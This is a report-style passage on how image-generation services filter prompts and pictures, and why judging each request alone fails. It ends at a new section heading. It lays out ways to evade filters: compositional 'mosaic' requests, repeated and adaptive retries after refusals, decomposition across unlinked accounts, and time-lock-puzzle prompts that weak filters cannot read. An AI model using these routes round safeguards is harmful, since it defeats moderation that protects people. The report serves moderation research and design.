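# Prompt and output filters for image generators, and moderation that follows the user's trajectory

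## How image services check prompts and pictures

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most people use one through a company's product, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, or through other software that sends requests to the company's model over an API (a programming interface). OpenAI puts its volume at more than 3 billion images a week, according to the September 2026 news report *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*.

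Providers forbid some requests, such as those for sexual pictures of real people or propaganda for violent groups, and use filters to enforce these rules. A prompt-level filter checks the text of one request, and any picture uploaded with it, before generation starts. An output-level filter checks one finished picture before the user receives it. Both usually rely on per-item judgement, which means assessing each prompt or picture without reference to earlier ones.

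But people rarely stop at one request. They retry, reword and edit, and a series of requests can reveal something that no single request does. Whether moderation should also follow the series depends first on what the existing checks do.

### One request, from prompt to picture

In the crudest check, software compares the prompt with a list of forbidden terms and refuses it if it finds one. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) places such lists among the earlier methods, together with text classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Google's Imagen model, for example, can return a score for each of twelve categories, including violence, illicit drugs and politics, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. Google blocks content whose score passes a set threshold in certain categories, while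 others, such as health, are scored but never cause a block.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes "safety classifiers" that judge the request before it goes to the image model. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a large language model doing policy checks at that stage instead.

Image services often rewrite a user's prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation shows a short request for a cat hugging an otter expanded into a longer prompt with a mood and a style, which developers can read in a field named "revised_prompt". Rewriting can also serve safety. In SPOT, a language model proposes variants of a risky prompt and ranks each by its distance from the original plus a penalty for any estimated risk above a chosen tolerance. The system makes a picture from the best variant, and a second model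 checks the picture against the same tolerance. If the picture fails, the process repeats, up to a fixed number of attempts. SPOT returns the last picture even if it fails the check, so it can't guarantee that every picture meets the tolerance. Lee and colleagues report relative reductions of 14.2% to 44.4% in inappropriate content compared with strong competing methods.

The model itself may also refuse a request, which Google Cloud distinguishes from filtering in its documentation for Gemini's image models. When the model refuses, it usually replies in text that it cannot make unsafe images, and the API reports a normal finish. When a filter blocks the prompt or the picture, the API returns a specific reason instead. A count of blocked requests therefore leaves out the model's refusals.

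Output-level filters check the picture after it is generated. The open-source Stable Diffusion model has a simple one, the Safety Checker, which replaces a flagged picture with a black image. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeGuider* that such filters are popular with providers because they work independently of the model. They also complain that a black image is poor service for someone who merely worded a prompt carelessly. OpenAI uses a "safety reasoning model" to check the text and images going in and then the finished picture. The September card adds a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt, since an edit can be malicious even when the photograph and the instruction each look ordinary.

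In April, OpenAI published counts of what its prompt and image checks caught in a test. It ran prompts designed to provoke violations and obtained 3,112 images, 685 of which an automated grader judged to break the rules. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658, including 60 that only the prompt check caught, and missed 27. If the two checks' misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 20 images, so their misses overlap slightly more than chance would predict, but each check still catches images that the other misses.

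The balance between blocking requests and relying on the model to produce a safe picture varies greatly by subject. In the September tests of the main Images 2.5 model, 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content ended in a block and 10.4% in a safe picture. For political content the figures were 9.2% and 90.4%, so safety there depended mostly on the model itself. Across all categories, 1.09% of the prompts led to a violating picture that the user would have seen, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that OpenAI did not find statistically significant. These results are a limited guide to what happens with persistent users, because the set of prompts was fixed and none was a reaction to an earlier refusal.

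### Runway's checks on live video

Runway, a company that makes video generators, has described its moderation in unusual detail. According to *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), its products normally scan the user's prompt and any uploaded image or video, generate the result, scan it, and then show or block it. This order doesn't work for live generation, because the user watches the video while the model is still making it, so a scan at the end would come too late.

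Runway checks the input quickly, then sends frames to a classifier while the video plays and halts the stream if the classifier flags one. The classifier, CoPE-B from the company Zentropi, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion on each pass, which keeps it fast. A review takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check stopped the worst content, but borderline inputs, which are more likely to pass it, sometimes produced a glimpse of nudity before the stream halted.

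Before the user can download or share the video, Runway checks it once more as a whole. McDowell explains that a frame can look fine alone and still be a problem in the context of the full video. Separate pictures that are harmless alone can also take on a harmful meaning in relation to each other, which researchers call compositional harm. Runway's final check covers only the current video, not the user's earlier ones. The company also looks at accounts over time and automatically suspends users who repeatedly break its rules, but this might not catch a series in which every request had passed.

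### Why services judge one item at a time

Speed is the most obvious reason. A live stream can tolerate a half-second delay, but a judge that had to go through an hour of earlier prompts and pictures would probably take longer, and it would cost more. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a model that reasons from a written policy to a verdict, and warns that this reasoning can take considerable time and computing power. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than the reasoning model. For a narrow question about one picture, the cheaper classifier may well be more accurate.

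A per-item filter also needs no stored history. The provider may keep logs for other purposes, but the decision uses only the current request, and anyone who reviews it later needs nothing else. For example, users who want to dispute a block by Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, send in the ID of that one request.

Services differ in how much they tell users about why a request was blocked. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* lists two statuses, one for a flagged input and one for a flagged result. Developers can set the strictness from 0 to 5 with each request. Google's codes identify the category, such as violence or celebrity, and in most cases whether the prompt or the picture was at fault. Blocking a picture because of the ones before it would be much harder to explain to the user.

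These explanations also encourage users to try again. Black Forest Labs advises users first to rephrase, and it does not charge for blocked requests. Imagen's error message likewise suggests rephrasing the prompt. This advice helps people whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake, but it also turns a single request into a series, and a per-item filter checks the second attempt without considering the first.

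### From single prompts to conversations

Checking each prompt and picture separately suited older image generators, which made each picture from a single prompt, independently of the previous one. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes how the new system could also take images as input and transform them. These changes made multi-turn image generation practical, so users could make or edit pictures over several exchanges while the system kept the earlier prompts and images.

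OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends that developers use one interface to make or edit a single picture from one prompt, and another for conversations. In the conversational interface, the developer's software passes along the earlier picture or an identifier for the previous response. The model then has the earlier material in its context (the text and images it works from), and by default it chooses whether to edit the existing picture or start a new one. The guide's example of a follow-up is "Now make it look realistic". A text filter that received only those five words would have almost nothing to judge, because they don't describe the picture.

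Some image models accept a long context. Google DeepMind's June model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), gives a limit of one million tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and images. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* page gives a lower limit of 65,536 input tokens but recommends that model for complex and multi-turn work. Providers also now compete on how well a picture survives repeated changes, so what a user has built up over many steps is more likely to remain intact after the next one. OpenAI advertised Images 2.5 as better at following instructions "across multiple turns", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2.1, which reached the Google Pics app in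 November, is less likely to make changes that nobody requested.

The generator keeps the conversation history, but the filter may not use it. Google DeepMind had people compare models on multi-turn conversations to test capability. Its model card lists safety filtering among the mitigations but does not describe what the filter receives. OpenAI gives more detail, writing that its monitor checks all text and image input to the image generation tool, but it does not state whether that input includes the earlier conversation. OpenAI does review conversations offline for signs of biological misuse, using reasoning models and human reviewers, and in some cases it suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern. So at least one part of the industry already moderates by history, though it does so after the fact.

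### What "trajectory" means

A trajectory is the ordered series of a user's prompts and uploads and the refusals and pictures the service returns. It includes refusals because users learn from them. Trajectory-aware moderation uses the trajectory so far to decide on the current request. The conversation-level monitors that researchers have tested are one form of it.

The smallest useful scale for tracking a user is the session, a single conversation or sitting. A multi-turn generator already has most of the session in its context, so a filter could in principle use it too. The next scale is the account. A user who opens a new chat remembers the old one, but its context doesn't carry over, so a moderator needs stored records tied to an identity to connect the two.

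Users with separate accounts also share what they learn. Qi and colleagues mention I2P, a collection of prompts that researchers gathered from online communities and that lead models to produce inappropriate images. Images 2.5 has a "shared prompts" feature meant for ordinary creative use, which shows how easily wording spreads between users. Because of this sharing, no single account contains the whole series of prompts, and suspending one user does not undo what the others have learned.

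"Trajectory" also has an unrelated technical meaning. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. The sequence of steps is the denoising trajectory. Some safety methods act during these steps. *SafeGuide*, for instance, adjusts the timing and strength of a correction because unsafe content emerges at different phases for different prompts. These methods work within the generation of a single picture and don't use the user's earlier requests. In this report, "trajectory" without "denoising" always means the user's trajectory.

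### Recall, false alarms and precision

Any filter, whether it judges one picture or a year of them, makes two kinds of mistake. It misses harmful cases and it flags harmless ones. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the requests this detector flags are therefore harmless.

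Precision depends on how rare the harm is. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful and the detector worked as well as before, it would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 harmless ones, for a precision of roughly 4%. At 3 billion pictures a week, nearly all of them presumably harmless, even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would wrongly block about 3 million.

Providers' headline figures can reflect how often the model produces violating images as well as how well the filters catch them. In its April tests, OpenAI reported that 99.1% of images in the standard mode were either harmless or blocked, and 99.2% in a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws. The filters' combined recall was 96.1% in the standard mode but only 87.5% in the thinking mode. The thinking mode still matched the standard mode's overall result because it produced far fewer violating images, 6.7% against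 22.0%. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for its filters in either the April or the September card, and because every test prompt was designed to elicit a violation, the tests could not have shown how often the filters wrongly block ordinary users.

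## Theory: what judging each request alone cannot detect

A filter can do well on single requests and still fail over a series, for three reasons. Items may be harmful only in combination (composition). A user may keep trying until an imperfect filter lets something through (repetition), or may learn from each result how to ask next time (adaptation). A more accurate per-item filter helps against repetition but not against composition.

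### Composition: four harmless pictures

Suppose users make two-panel comic strips and request each panel separately. The first panel is A or C, and the second is B or D:

- A: a refugee family at the door of their new home
- B: a street banner welcoming the new neighbours from Syria
- C: rats in a cellar
- D: a pest-control van

None of these pictures breaks a rule. The family followed by the banner (A-B) makes a friendly strip, and the rats followed by the van (C-D) make an ordinary one. But the family followed by the van (A-D) and the rats followed by the banner (C-B) both present refugees as vermin.

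A per-item filter has to accept or refuse each panel without knowing its partner. To stop both harmful strips, A-D and C-B, it must block A or D, and also C or B. But blocking A or B also loses the harmless strip A-B, and blocking C or D loses the harmless strip C-D. The filter therefore can't stop both harmful strips without losing at least one harmless one. Better training wouldn't help, because every panel belongs to one harmless strip and one harmful one.

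*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves that if a monitor receives one item at a time, however capable it is, its recall can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than the total variation distance between the items it receives from harmful cases and those it receives from harmless ones. That distance runs from 0, when harmful and harmless cases supply the same mix of items, to 1, when they have no item in common. If all four strips are equally common, the distance is 0, and a per-panel filter does no better than chance. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) derives an equivalent bound for a different problem, private data leaking between customers of a shared system. It bounds balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful cases blocked and the share of harmless cases approved. At a distance of 0.1, balanced accuracy can't exceed 55%.

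Keeping a history doesn't solve the problem if the history is only a sum. An additive history score gives each request a risk score, keeps a running total and raises an alarm above a threshold. With invented scores of 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.4 for D, the four strips come out as follows:

| Strip | Meaning | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| A-B | Harmless | 0.3 |
| C-D | Harmless | 0.7 |
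| A-D | Harmful | 0.6 |
| C-B | Harmful | 0.4 |

To catch both harmful strips, the threshold must be below 0.4, and then the harmless C-D raises an alarm too. Other scores would fail in the same way, because the two harmful totals have the same sum as the two harmless totals, A + B + C + D. If both harmful totals exceed a threshold T, this sum exceeds 2T, so at least one harmless total must also exceed T.

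Giving older requests less weight doesn't remove this limitation, because A and C always come first and B and D always come second, so the harmful and harmless totals remain equal. Multiplying the estimated probabilities that each request is harmless doesn't help either, because it is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which gives the same equation. Cumulative alarm rules, described in a later section, can still catch users whose individual requests each carry some risk, but they fail when the risk lies entirely in the combination of requests.

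Joint reading gives one judge the whole history, so the verdict on D can depend on whether A or C came before it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) analyses monitors of this sort, which use the entire sequence of actions so far to decide whether to allow the next one. An exact monitor stops every sequence at the step where it would become forbidden and never stops a permitted one. The paper proves that an exact monitor exists if and only if the forbidden set is decidable, meaning that a program could determine whether any given sequence is forbidden. The rule for the four panels is easy to write. It allows D after C and B after A, and refuses D after A and B after C. A real service's rule would be much harder to write because it would have to recognize harmful combinations among pictures that nobody has listed in advance.

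### Repetition: the same odds, many times

If a filter misses 2% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 9.6% for 5 attempts and 63.6% for 50, and it first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt. Halving the miss rate to 1% moves that point to the 69th attempt, so a better filter delays persistent users, but they are still likely to succeed if they keep trying.

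The 2% is illustrative, and independence is a strong assumption. If a prompt-level filter always returns the same verdict for the same text, the 2% would be the share of requests that always pass, and resending a blocked one wouldn't help. Output-level filters are more exposed to repeated requests, because a generator usually makes a different picture each time it receives the same prompt, and each new picture is another chance for the filter to err.

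Fifty people who each try once have the same combined odds of getting past a per-item filter as one person who tries fifty times. But the one person leaves a trajectory with up to 49 refusals, evidence that the filter never uses. It is less clear how much that evidence is worth, since someone who follows the provider's advice to rephrase a harmless request can also get a run of refusals.

### Adaptation: odds that improve

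Users who learn from refusals have better odds of getting past the filter with each attempt. If the miss rate doubles each time, from 2% on the first attempt to 32% on the fifth, the chance that the filter catches all five is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68, or about 49.4%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore about 50.6%, which took 35 attempts to reach without learning. The doubling is again hypothetical, and the next section covers what users actually do after a refusal.

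*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of obtaining one blocked item as 1 − ∏(1 − aⱼ), where aⱼ is the chance that attempt j passes after all the earlier ones failed. The formula describes repetition if aⱼ stays constant and adaptation if it rises.

When a harmful result needs several items, all of them must pass the filter, so their chances multiply. If three items each pass 20% of the time, a user who tries each one once has only a 0.8% chance of obtaining all three. With ten independent attempts at each, the chance rises to 71%. Composition and repetition can therefore reinforce each other, and a filter that blocks most single attempts may offer little protection over a long session.

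Sun and colleagues also prove that an attacker can succeed by learning only whether each request passed. A user who keeps experimenting will eventually find the approach with the highest pass rate, and if that rate is above zero for every necessary item, success becomes nearly certain with enough attempts. The service learns much less from the same refusals, because it can't tell from a block alone whether it stopped an attacker or an ordinary customer. The proof assumes that the service handles every attempt from the same clean state. A monitor that became stricter after each refusal would break that assumption if it could recognize the returning user.

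### Forbidden results from permitted parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give a more general, theoretical counterpart of the strip example for language models. They define censorship as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. They observe that any complex text consists of parts and a structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure can request the parts in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. Each part is permitted, so the function works as designed and the user still obtains the forbidden whole. They call this a mosaic prompt.

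In the extreme case, a sufficiently obedient model could convey any forbidden text one bit at a time using only two permitted outputs, one for 0 and the other for 1. This assumes that the model can follow the encoding reliably and that no prompt filter blocks the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that mosaic prompts often demand a lot of the user. For example, a model that supplies single letters doesn't help a user who must already know the forbidden text to arrange them. The danger depends on how much of the difficulty lies in producing the parts rather than assembling them.

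Their paper contains two other impossibility results, with different assumptions. In the first, a model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer and the user may know how to reverse it, so any innocent-looking answer might be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter that must treat the disguised and plain versions alike has to permit either everything or nothing. The second rests on Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length.

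The follow-up paper *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures leakage as how much an answer raises a user's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. If a safeguard limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, the limit for k answers is kε plus a term for the dependence between them. A limit that is safe for one request can therefore be far too loose for twenty.

Tightening the limit makes the system less useful for everyone. Suppose one uncensored answer could leak 1 unit, twenty answers together may leak at most 1 unit, and the dependence term is zero. Each answer may then leak only 0.05 units on average. The 2024 paper proposes a safeguard that meets such a limit by returning the real answer at random and an empty reply the rest of the time. With these numbers, it would give the real answer to 5% of requests, and harmless users who asked the affected questions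 would lose 95% of the benefit. The loss is this large because the safeguard doesn't track earlier requests, so it has to treat every request as though it might be one of twenty from the same person.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues argue that AI safety needs a change like the one that took place in data privacy. Data holders used to remove names from records and assume that this made people anonymous, until researchers identified individuals from combinations of the remaining details. Privacy theorists then developed ways to limit what repeated releases of data could reveal in total.

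### When the filter is weaker than the model

A filter can also fail on a single prompt because it has too little computing time to interpret it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. A later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), presents the same main results.

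The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create and slow to solve. In the best-known version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to obtain n and picks a starting number r. The solver must square r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If the primes are 7 and 11, for example, n is 77, and ten squarings starting from 2 lead to 16. The creator can get the same result by dividing 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computing 2⁴ = 16. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are large, nobody who lacks them can avoid the long sequence of squarings, even with many computers working in parallel.

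Ball and colleagues show that a sender could lock a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and use the puzzle to determine the random word choices in an otherwise ordinary prompt. A suitable model would recover the puzzle, run long enough to solve it and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model couldn't even tell that the prompt contained a puzzle.

The proof holds only if the filter is substantially weaker than the model and accepts ordinary prompts, since a filter that refuses everything is trivially safe. Ordinary prompts must also be varied enough to hide information in. Most importantly, the proof constructs a special model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. It shows that such a model exists, not that every commercial model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside party who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever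 the model contains. This reasoning works well for regulators and other third parties, but less well for a company that built both the model and the filter and can examine them together.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. That is broader than the theorem, which shows that one model can defeat every sufficiently weak filter. The article's explanation of why this weakness is common is better supported. A filter is worth using only if it is smaller and faster than the model, which also makes it less powerful. Ball and colleagues give the example of the largest Llama Guard 4 safety model, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than they believe GPT-5 or Gemini has.

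Their theorem about output filters allows the filter to be more powerful than the model. But it assumes that nobody can consult the true measure of harm when the filter decides, and that this measure may take far more computation than the filter can perform. Their example of such harm is a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They say that building an output filter is trivial where harm is easy to recognize.

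A third theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts. It draws on watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a text. If a watermark can survive a given class of edits, a filter that makes only those edits can't reliably remove a hidden harmful signal either. But no known watermark survives every edit, and image services that rewrite a short request into a long new prompt may change the text too much for the theorem to apply.

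### From language models to pictures

These proofs all concern text, and they apply unevenly to images. The theorem about weak prompt-level filters assumes a model that can work through a long calculation before it responds. A traditional image generator, which turns a description directly into a picture, probably can't do that. A chat model that reasons before it draws comes much closer, so the theorem has become more relevant as image generation has moved into chat products.

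Even then, the service can check the finished picture. An output filter can recognize nudity or gore regardless of how the prompt led to it. Some providers also use large reasoning models as judges, which narrows the gap in power that the proof depends on. So for harm that is plainly visible in one picture, the results of Ball and colleagues give little reason to abandon filters.

Other harms aren't visible in the picture. An AI-made sexualized picture of a real person is non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) if that person didn't agree to it, and a filter can't determine this from the pixels, even with more computing power. This resembles the hidden measure of harm in the output theorem, except that here the filter lacks information rather than time.

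The results about disguise and undecidability probably matter less for pictures. An image model that generates pictures from a description may not be able to apply an exact reversible transformation to its output, though a chat model with programming tools might. Prompts and pictures also have a limited size, so there are finitely many possible sequences of a given length, and any finite set is decidable in principle. The practical problem is that people disagree about which pictures are harmful, and theorems about computation can't resolve that disagreement.

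The theory's account of composition, in which a user combines individually acceptable outputs into a harmful whole, applies most fully to images. Joining pieces of a computer program takes knowledge, but anyone can put two pictures side by side, and viewers will make the connection. Glukhov, Han and colleagues mention deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or recordings of people, as something a user can build this way. Their measure of leakage fits pictures less well because it counts information about the answer to a question, and a hateful strip of pictures does harm without teaching anyone anything.

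### What keeping a history can and cannot solve

A monitor that remembers earlier requests has more information than a per-item filter, which may be enough to detect composition within one session. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that their all-or-nothing result would not apply to "global" methods that use both the user's inputs and the model's outputs, although such methods would remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts. But storing earlier prompts doesn't give a monitor the computing power it needs to understand the current one.

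Tests on text suggest that history helps modestly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors that received only the current message with monitors that received everything so far, on harmful tasks split into parts. It measured AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. History raised the AUC of all nine language models tested, by 0.033 to 0.089. Gemma's, for example, rose from 0.909 to 0.961. Since the monitors without history already scored around 0.9, single messages in this artificial data apparently still contained many clues. The four comic panels individually contain none, so reading messages together should help more in cases like that.

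The service also can't tell from a user's history what they will do with the pictures. Someone who wants both harmless strips will request panels A, B, C and D, and so will someone who wants both harmful ones. After the fourth request their histories may be identical, and either user can assemble any of the four strips with ordinary editing software. The service can judge the combination if it makes the whole strip, but if it supplies only the panels, it must guess how they will be arranged, even if it interprets all the requests together perfectly.

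Detection is even harder when requests are spread across separate accounts. Sun and colleagues consider an ideal monitor with every account's complete history, unlimited computing power and perfect information about what each request provides. They compare two situations in which the service receives the same requests. In one, the accounts belong to people who never meet, and in the other, the account holders pool their results outside the service. The monitor's records are identical in both situations, so it must act the same way in both. Better classifiers wouldn't help, because they would compute the same results from the same records.

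The effect of not knowing who pools results can be calculated. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 91 harmful tasks from 365 necessary pieces. Suppose that for each piece there is one harmless request that the monitor can't tell from the attacker's. Stopping a task requires blocking one of its pieces, so stopping all 91 also means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%. If the service will tolerate wrongly blocking only 1% of those requests, their formula gives an attacker a 96% chance of success at the least protected task, even against the best possible monitor. With five attempts at each piece, the chance rises to 99.2%. These were programming tasks and the assumptions favour the attacker, but the formula doesn't depend on what the pieces are.

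A service can do better when harmless users return under stable, recognizable accounts and attackers arrive under new ones. It can then refuse a newcomer's first request for a sensitive item with little effect on other users. This advantage disappears if attackers can retry and learn what passes, unless the service can link their identities by some independent means or make new identities hard to obtain. Sun and colleagues also suggest controlling how people use the answers, which seems difficult for pictures that users can download.

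Some violations appear only when a monitor compares separate histories. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) examines AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through a series of actions, and considers eight classes of violation in which each action can be permissible but the combination is not. It analyses the designs of several safeguards without running them. Approving each action separately catches none of the eight classes. The best designs that follow a single run catch seven, though catching one of those seven may cause false alarms. The last class requires an auditor that compares runs. For an image service, the equivalent would be comparing sessions or accounts.

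## Experiments and prompt logs on how users adapt

The previous section's calculations about adaptation used invented rates of learning. Researchers have measured how real users, mostly people with no harmful aim, change a prompt after they get a picture, how often they reuse prompts, and how the pictures on a whole platform change over the years. They know much less about what people do after a refusal, because these studies either involved no filter or left blocked prompts out of the data.

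### Copying a picture in ten attempts

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from December 2023. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best picture ranked in the top 20% earned another $8.

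The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three systems without telling them which. One group used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the other two used the newer DALL-E 3. OpenAI's software normally had the language model GPT-4 rewrite every DALL-E 3 prompt before the image model received it. The researchers left this hidden rewriting on for one DALL-E 3 group. For the other, they attached a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged.

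They recruited 2,059 people and analysed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 of them, excluding anyone who wrote fewer than ten prompts, sent the same one five or more times in a row, or didn't finish a survey afterwards. An earlier version with the same title, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), has the same totals and adds the group sizes: 655 people with DALL-E 2, 609 with DALL-E 3 and rewriting, and 629 with DALL-E 3 and the instruction not to rewrite. Despite the instruction, GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts in the last group, though less heavily, so the comparison between the two DALL-E 3 groups is between more rewriting and less.

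The researchers scored the pictures with CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Because a generator makes a different picture each time, they made ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the scores. The DALL-E 3 group with less rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, a fairly small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations.

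DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average than the other group's, and the gap widened with each attempt. They were more likely to build on their previous prompt than to start over. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. Participants didn't know which model they had, so these differences were most likely a response to the images.

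The researchers then ran each group's prompts through the other group's model, to find out how much of the gain came from the better model and how much from the better prompts. The table gives the change in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

| Prompts written by | Pictures from DALL-E 2 | Pictures from DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
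| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Users' adaptation of their prompts contributed about as much to the total gain as the model upgrade. Moving the old prompts to the new model added 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. On DALL-E 3, the prompts that its own users had written scored a further 0.0079 higher, about 48% of the gain. The researchers estimated each effect separately, so the parts don't add up exactly.

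The 48% is a share of the gain from switching models, and that gain was small. It isn't a rate of learning per attempt, so it can't replace the invented rates in the previous section. The experiment shows that ordinary people adapt within half an hour without training, and that their results improve because of it.

The adapted prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. If this holds more generally, a service that changes its model may make some of its users' prompting skills useless. But DALL-E 2 was the weaker model and probably couldn't use the longer descriptions, so an upgrade to a stronger model might not have this effect.

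### Open-ended goals and hidden rewriting

In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task. They recruited 2,067 people to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley, and analysed the results from 1,857 of them. Participants had no target to match, so the researchers had a language model compare nearly 21 million pairs of logos and converted its choices into quality scores.

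DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time their adaptation accounted for only roughly 7% of the improvement over DALL-E 2, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The scores may be too noisy to reveal a small benefit. People asked to judge some of the pairs often disagreed with one another.

I would be wary of applying either percentage to people trying to get past a filter. The copying task, where adaptation helped, resembles trying to get one particular forbidden picture, because the goal is fixed. The goal is looser for someone who would accept many different explicit pictures. Participants in the copying task could also see how close they had come, whereas a user who is refused may learn only that the attempt failed.

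 The experiments suggest only that adaptation pays more when the goal is precise.

In the copying task, hidden rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't suit the target, but in the logo task it made no clear difference. Some services also rewrite prompts for safety, as SPOT does. This might slow a user who is getting closer to a forbidden picture, but it would equally frustrate a designer trying to match a reference photograph. Jahani and colleagues didn't test rewriting for safety, and their participants, unlike developers today, never saw the rewritten text and so couldn't learn from it.

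Neither experiment covers refusals, because the researchers treated prompts that triggered a safety filter as technical problems and excluded them. At ten prompts each, the 1,893 people in the copying task would have written 18,930 prompts. The analysis is missing 370 of these (2%), for all reasons combined. The systems also handled each prompt independently, and the researchers told participants this, so users of multi-turn products may adapt quite differently.

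### Paying people to get past a moderated model

In *Moderator*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave people a reason to try to get around a safeguard that changes the image model itself. An administrator writes a policy that specifies what the model shouldn't depict and in what context. The software has the model generate examples of that content and trains a copy to produce more of it. It then calculates how the training changed the copy's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and adjusts the original's weights in the opposite direction. The edited model is worse at depicting the forbidden content but never refuses a request, so a user whose attempt fails gets a picture without the forbidden element.

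The researchers recruited 32 people from their own institutions, with an average age of about 22. The tasks used harmless stand-ins for the forbidden content, such as a cat in place of a snake. Each person received two of six scenarios and tried each one on both Stable Diffusion XL and an edited version of it. Participants had 15 attempts per task and didn't know the policy. They earned $1 for taking part and another $1 for getting past the moderation.

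Everyone succeeded quickly with the original model. With the edited one, 65% did not succeed within 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times more attempts than with the original model. The 8.3 figure probably understates how much the safeguard slowed people down, because it leaves out everyone who ran out of attempts, including anyone who would have succeeded later.

The failure rate depends just as much on the limit of 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 35% success rate over 15 attempts would imply a chance of 1 − 0.65^(1/15), or about 2.8%, per attempt. At that rate, 76% of people would succeed within 50 attempts. But users who have already failed 15 times may be less skilled or have a harder scenario, which would make later successes rarer, while learning would make them more common. Separating these effects would require the success rate at each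 successive attempt, which the two published figures don't provide.

The study was also small, with 32 participants, so the margin of error on the 65% is about 17 percentage points either way. A dollar is a weak incentive compared with what might motivate someone who really wants a forbidden picture. The study is still useful evidence that a safeguard can stop most casual attempts while a substantial minority get through by persisting. But it can't show how people respond to a refusal, because the participants never received one.

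### How prompts change within a Midjourney thread

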